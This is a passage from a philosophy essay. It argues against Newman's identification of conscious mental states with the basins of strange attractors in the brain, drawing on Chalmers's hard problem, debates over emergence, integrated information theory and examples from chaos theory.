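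The recordings also do not show whether the changes come from the loss of consciousness or from the drug. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (2020) used rats under the anaesthetic sevoflurane to separate the two. Injecting carbachol into the prefrontal cortex made the rats' EEGs more complex and woke them, although they were still receiving the anaesthetic. Injecting it into the parietal cortex also made their EEGs more complex but did not wake them. The study did not measure distance from the edge of chaos, but it shows that an EEG change that usually accompanies waking can occur without it.

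In 2026, the idea that conscious brains operate near a critical point had support, but the evidence had important gaps. *From structure to experience* (2026) describes a growing body of evidence for the idea, but adds that few studies have examined the effect of psychedelics. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a 2026 review, reports that nobody had directly tested for criticality in recordings from the thalamus of patients with these disorders. It cites as indirect support a 2025 study in which patients with moderately stable rhythms in the central thalamus were more likely to recover than those whose rhythms were very stable or very irregular.

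None of these studies gives new support to the claim that brain activity has a low-dimensional strange attractor. Whether a system is near the edge of chaos depends on its parameters, not on which basin its state is in. With a multiplier of 3.56, for example, the logistic map is close to the edge, but its attractor is an ordinary cycle of eight values.

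## Could chaos account for conscious experience?

Newman has to show that the brain has strange attractors and connect them with thoughts and sensations. In 1996 he concluded only that a non-reductive account of the mind was possible, but in 2001 he identified being in an occurrent mental state with being in the basin of a strange attractor of some subsystem of the brain. An occurrent state is one that is happening now, such as a toothache or the thought that it is raining, unlike a belief that someone keeps while asleep.

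Since different subsystems can be in different basins, a patient can have a toothache and think about the rain at the same time. But the pain and the thought belong to a single experience, and separate attractors in separate subsystems do not explain this. The problem matters to Newman because his dissertation had traced the mind–body problem to four features of consciousness: its unity, its subjective character, its intentionality (the fact that thoughts are about things) and people's ability to introspect.

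### The argument by elimination

Newman arrived at strange attractors by ruling out the alternatives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain loses energy, so each of its subsystems ends up on an attractor.
2. The attractor must be a point of rest, a closed loop, a torus or a strange attractor.
3. Mental life does not settle into one unchanging state, which rules out a point of rest.
4. It does not go round in a regular cycle, which rules out a loop.
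5. It never repeats, which rules out a torus.
6. The attractor is therefore strange.

Step 5 fails as it stands, because motion on a torus need never exactly repeat either. Sensitive dependence distinguishes a strange attractor from a torus, so Newman would need evidence that people who return to almost the same brain state go on to think different thoughts. That may well be true, but introspection can't establish it, because two brain states can feel alike without being nearly the same.

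Steps 3 to 5 also assume that how experience seems is a good guide to the brain's dynamics. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It says that the entropy of brain activity, roughly its variety, can be high both in exceptionally rich experiences and in minimal phenomenal experiences, in which people are conscious of almost nothing in particular. Its explanation is that richness depends on how many parameters the brain's model of reality uses, while entropy reflects how many explanations of the sensory input remain plausible. If an almost empty experience can accompany highly varied brain activity, a restless experience might accompany quite regular activity.

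Some theorists even allow that a system at rest could have an experience. Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a system at a fixed point is dynamically "dead" but might still have an experience, such as one of "pure presence". This claim follows from the theory rather than from observation, so it gives anyone who rejects the theory little reason to accept it. Still, Newman can't simply assume that a system at a fixed point has no experience.

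The list in step 2 leaves out noise. Suppose that each step shrinks a displacement x by a tenth and then adds a random kick:

x′ = 0.9x + kick

Without the kicks, x would go to zero and stay there. If the kicks are independent and have a standard deviation of s, x fluctuates forever with a standard deviation of s/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3s. It never settles or repeats, even though the underlying attractor is a point of rest. The brain has noise of this sort, because the ion channels in its neurons open and close at random.

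A system can also behave chaotically for a long time without having a strange attractor. The logistic map with a multiplier of 4.0001 has no attractor between 0 and 1. Almost every starting value in that range eventually produces a number above 1, after which the values become negative and decrease without limit. The motion is chaotic for about 300 steps on average before this happens, and anyone who watched only the first hundred would probably see no sign of the escape. Thoughts may last only seconds, while an attractor depends on what a system does over unlimited time, so a brain might never get beyond such a transient.

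Finally, the premises are about mental life as a whole, but Newman's conclusion is about each mental state. A tune need not repeat even if every note is a regular vibration. In the same way, a train of thought could pass through a long series of simple attractors without repeating. Skarda and Freeman's account of smell works like this, with a separate limit cycle for each odour a rabbit has learned.

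Newman's own identification makes this last alternative hard to dismiss. A trajectory that starts in a basin never leaves it unless something disturbs the system or changes its rule. So if a toothache consists in being in a certain basin, it can end only through some influence from outside the subsystem, such as the dentist's injection or activity elsewhere in the brain. Newman needs such influences to explain how a person moves from one mental state to the next. But they can explain by themselves why mental life is restless, even if the attractors are points of rest.

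### Privacy and indescribability

Newman thought that the lack of a finite definition explained why experience is private and cannot be fully put into words. Every description in words is finite, so if no finite description specifies the attractor that a person's brain is heading for, nobody can fully describe the corresponding experience. Other people can find out at most which class of attractors that attractor belongs to, so they cannot know exactly what the experience is.

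On this basis Newman claimed to offer a view across the explanatory gap, though not to derive the feeling of pain from physics. He thought someone who knew the mathematics of chaos could see, from the physical side, why some brain states would resist a complete physical description. The gap would then be expected, and would be no reason to doubt that experience depends on the brain.

The information missing from a finite description of a strange attractor is the wrong kind to account for conscious experience. Such a description leaves out only finer and finer detail, and mathematicians can draw the Lorenz attractor as precisely as anyone wants. But someone who has never smelled anything cannot learn even roughly what coffee smells like from a description.

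The same point applies to colour. Suppose a woman can distinguish a million colours. Twenty binary digits are enough to label each one, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a finite description can specify the colour she is seeing as precisely as she can distinguish it. A man blind from birth still could not learn from that description what the colour looks like. Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, lacked the same thing, and measuring other people's brains to more decimal places would not have supplied it.

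For an experience to be private, the person who has it must also know it in a way that others do not. Limits on measurement affect everyone alike, so the woman can't find the exact state of her neurons any better than a neurologist can. Newman could say that she doesn't need to measure the state, because she is in it. But a thunderstorm is in an exact state too, and nobody supposes that this gives it knowledge of that state.

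### Why the weather raises no such puzzle

The atmosphere is a standard example of a chaotic system, and people don't wonder what it is like to be the atmosphere. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) offers a way to understand how conscious experience differs. To explain the gene, biologists had to find out what stores and transmits hereditary information. Once they had shown how DNA does this, it made no sense to ask why DNA was also a gene. Similarly, an account of how the air and water move leaves no further question about why they amount to a storm. But an account of how we see still leaves the question of why seeing feels like anything, which Chalmers calls the hard problem.

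Chalmers then considered several extra ingredients that people had proposed as solutions, including quantum mechanics and chaos. He allowed that chaos might lead to a new account of how cognition works, but argued that "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics", so explaining why cognition comes with experience would be just as hard as before. He made a similar criticism of Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who had suggested that oscillations at 35 to 75 cycles per second were the basis of consciousness. Such oscillations might explain how the brain combines information about an object's colour and shape, but not why anyone experiences the combination.

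Newman has a reasonable answer to the comparison with the weather. He conceded that his view was a broad kind of functionalism, so an attractor must also play the right role in perception, thought and behaviour to count as a mental state. Storms have strange attractors, or something like them, but nothing in a storm plays those roles.

The answer works, but it attributes the difference between brains and storms to the role, which any functionalist could have done without mentioning chaos. It is also hard to reconcile with Newman's dissertation, which argued that functionalism could not solve the mind–body problem without additional resources and that emergence was a better account than functional realization. If chaos is the additional resource, it should help with cases that trouble functionalists. But the people of China in Block's thought experiment could use their radios to follow the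 rules of a chaotic system as easily as any others, and this would make it no easier to believe that the whole population felt pain.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* implies a stronger objection. If the theory is right, two systems can have the same inputs, outputs and internal dynamics and still differ in experience, because their parts affect one another differently. No attractor, strange or not, could then determine what an experience is like. A functionalist would take this conclusion as evidence against the theory, so the objection doesn't refute Newman, but it gives him another assumption to defend.

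### Explaining the structure of experience

Chalmers grants that an account of how the visual system tells colours apart may explain how colour experiences are related to one another, and perhaps also the geometry of the visual field. He calls this strategy "plausible but limited", because it takes for granted that there are experiences and explains only some of their structure. Newman could give a better reply by accepting this limit and claiming that attractors explain the structure, since he admitted that his view left much about qualia (the ways that experiences feel) unexplained.

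*Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics* (2017) shows what such research might look like. It relates the dimensions of attractors to integrated information, as a possible basis for a person's level of consciousness. It leaves the quality of experience for later work, but suggests studying it through finer features of attractors, such as the number of holes in each dimension.

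Hue is a natural case to try because hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. If the brain states for different hues also formed a ring, this might explain why purple looks closer to both red and blue than to yellow. That would be useful, but it would not explain why seeing any hue involves conscious experience at all.

But the ring does not have to contain chaos. A separate point of rest for each hue, with similar hues at neighbouring points, would give the same circle. "Ring" is also a short description, and an attractor's dimension and number of holes are finitely definable. If these features explain the structure of experience, the explanation relies on the kind of property that Newman's second clause excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos leaves open whether such approaches are a genuine advance in understanding consciousness.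 They could be an advance without supporting Newman's definition.

### A dilemma about mental kinds

Psychology needs kinds of mental state that different people can share. Two patients with toothache are both in pain, and one patient can be in pain on two different days. Newman has to say what these occasions have in common.

If pain is the property of being in the basin of any attractor in a certain class, and physics can define that class, then every occurrence of pain is an occurrence of a finitely definable property. Pain therefore fails the second clause and is not emergent.

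If pain is instead the property of being in the basin of one exact attractor, two people would hardly ever have the same kind of pain, and one person would hardly ever have the same kind twice. This is because the attractor depends on the strengths of a vast number of connections between neurons, which differ from person to person and change as a person learns. A law such as "pain makes people seek relief" would then apply to only a single occasion. Requiring only that the attractors be topologically equivalent might not help, since even neighbouring versions of the Lorenz attractor generally are not.

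Newman's best response is that pains are a class of attractors that physics cannot define. His definition allows this, because the definable class in its third clause can be wider than the mental kind. The definable class could be "strange attractors of this subsystem", and the pains could be an irregular selection from it. As a functionalist, Newman could add that an attractor is a pain because of the role it plays.

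But a role may also have a short description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly describes pain as a state that certain bodily injuries cause and that leads to certain cries and to treatment of the injury. If someone could complete this description in physical terms, pain would have a finite definition after all. If the role can be stated only in psychological terms, pain may well be irreducible, but for reasons like Fodor's or Davidson's, which would apply equally if every attractor in the class were a simple loop.

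### Consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence

Chalmers also rejects reduction, but for reasons that don't involve complexity. In *Varieties of Emergence*, a workshop paper that preceded his 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from lower-level truths, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if those truths are only unexpected. Gliders in the Game of Life are weakly emergent because they are surprising but follow from the rules and the starting pattern. Chalmers thinks there is "exactly one clear case" of strong emergence, consciousness.

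Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that consciousness qualifies. One is a version of Jackson's argument about Mary, with a colour-blind scientist in her place. The other is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems coherent. He still accepts that, in the actual world, a duplicate of someone's brain would have the same experiences. He attributes this to fundamental psychophysical laws, which connect physical states with experiences and do not follow from physics. He notes that Broad's trans-ordinal laws were similar.

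Chalmers imagines a being with unlimited powers of reasoning that knows all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness. In his view, it could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. It could also deduce the facts about the weather, even though weather is chaotic. So if Chalmers is right, chaos is the wrong kind of example for Newman. Chaos shows how hard it can be for humans to predict systems that follow simple laws, whereas the problem of consciousness would remain even for a being with no human limitations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos agrees that chaos is not emergent in the radical sense that involves brute laws or powers with no connection to anything else.

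Moore's undecidable systems come closest to an exception. But the being Chalmers imagines knows the physical facts about every place and time, so it would not need to derive what such a system does. It still could not deduce an experience of red from those facts.

Chalmers also separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. Behaviour would be emergent if extra laws made matter behave differently in certain complex arrangements, and he thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place to find this. An emergent quality could appear even if all matter moved exactly as the laws of physics require, and he thinks consciousness is one. If Koperski is right that attractors add nothing to what a system can do, a strange attractor gives Newman neither an emergent quality nor emergent behaviour.

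Many philosophers reject Chalmers's argument. Papineau's reply to the argument about Mary also applies to the colour-blind scientist. Wilson thinks some cases of consciousness are plausibly weakly emergent, which would make them compatible with physicalism. But this dispute would be the same if the brain had no chaotic dynamics. Newman could adopt Chalmers's psychophysical laws and say that they link experiences specifically to strange attractors. The laws would then account for the irreducibility, and Newman would have accepted the additions to physics that he had hoped to avoid by appealing to chaos.
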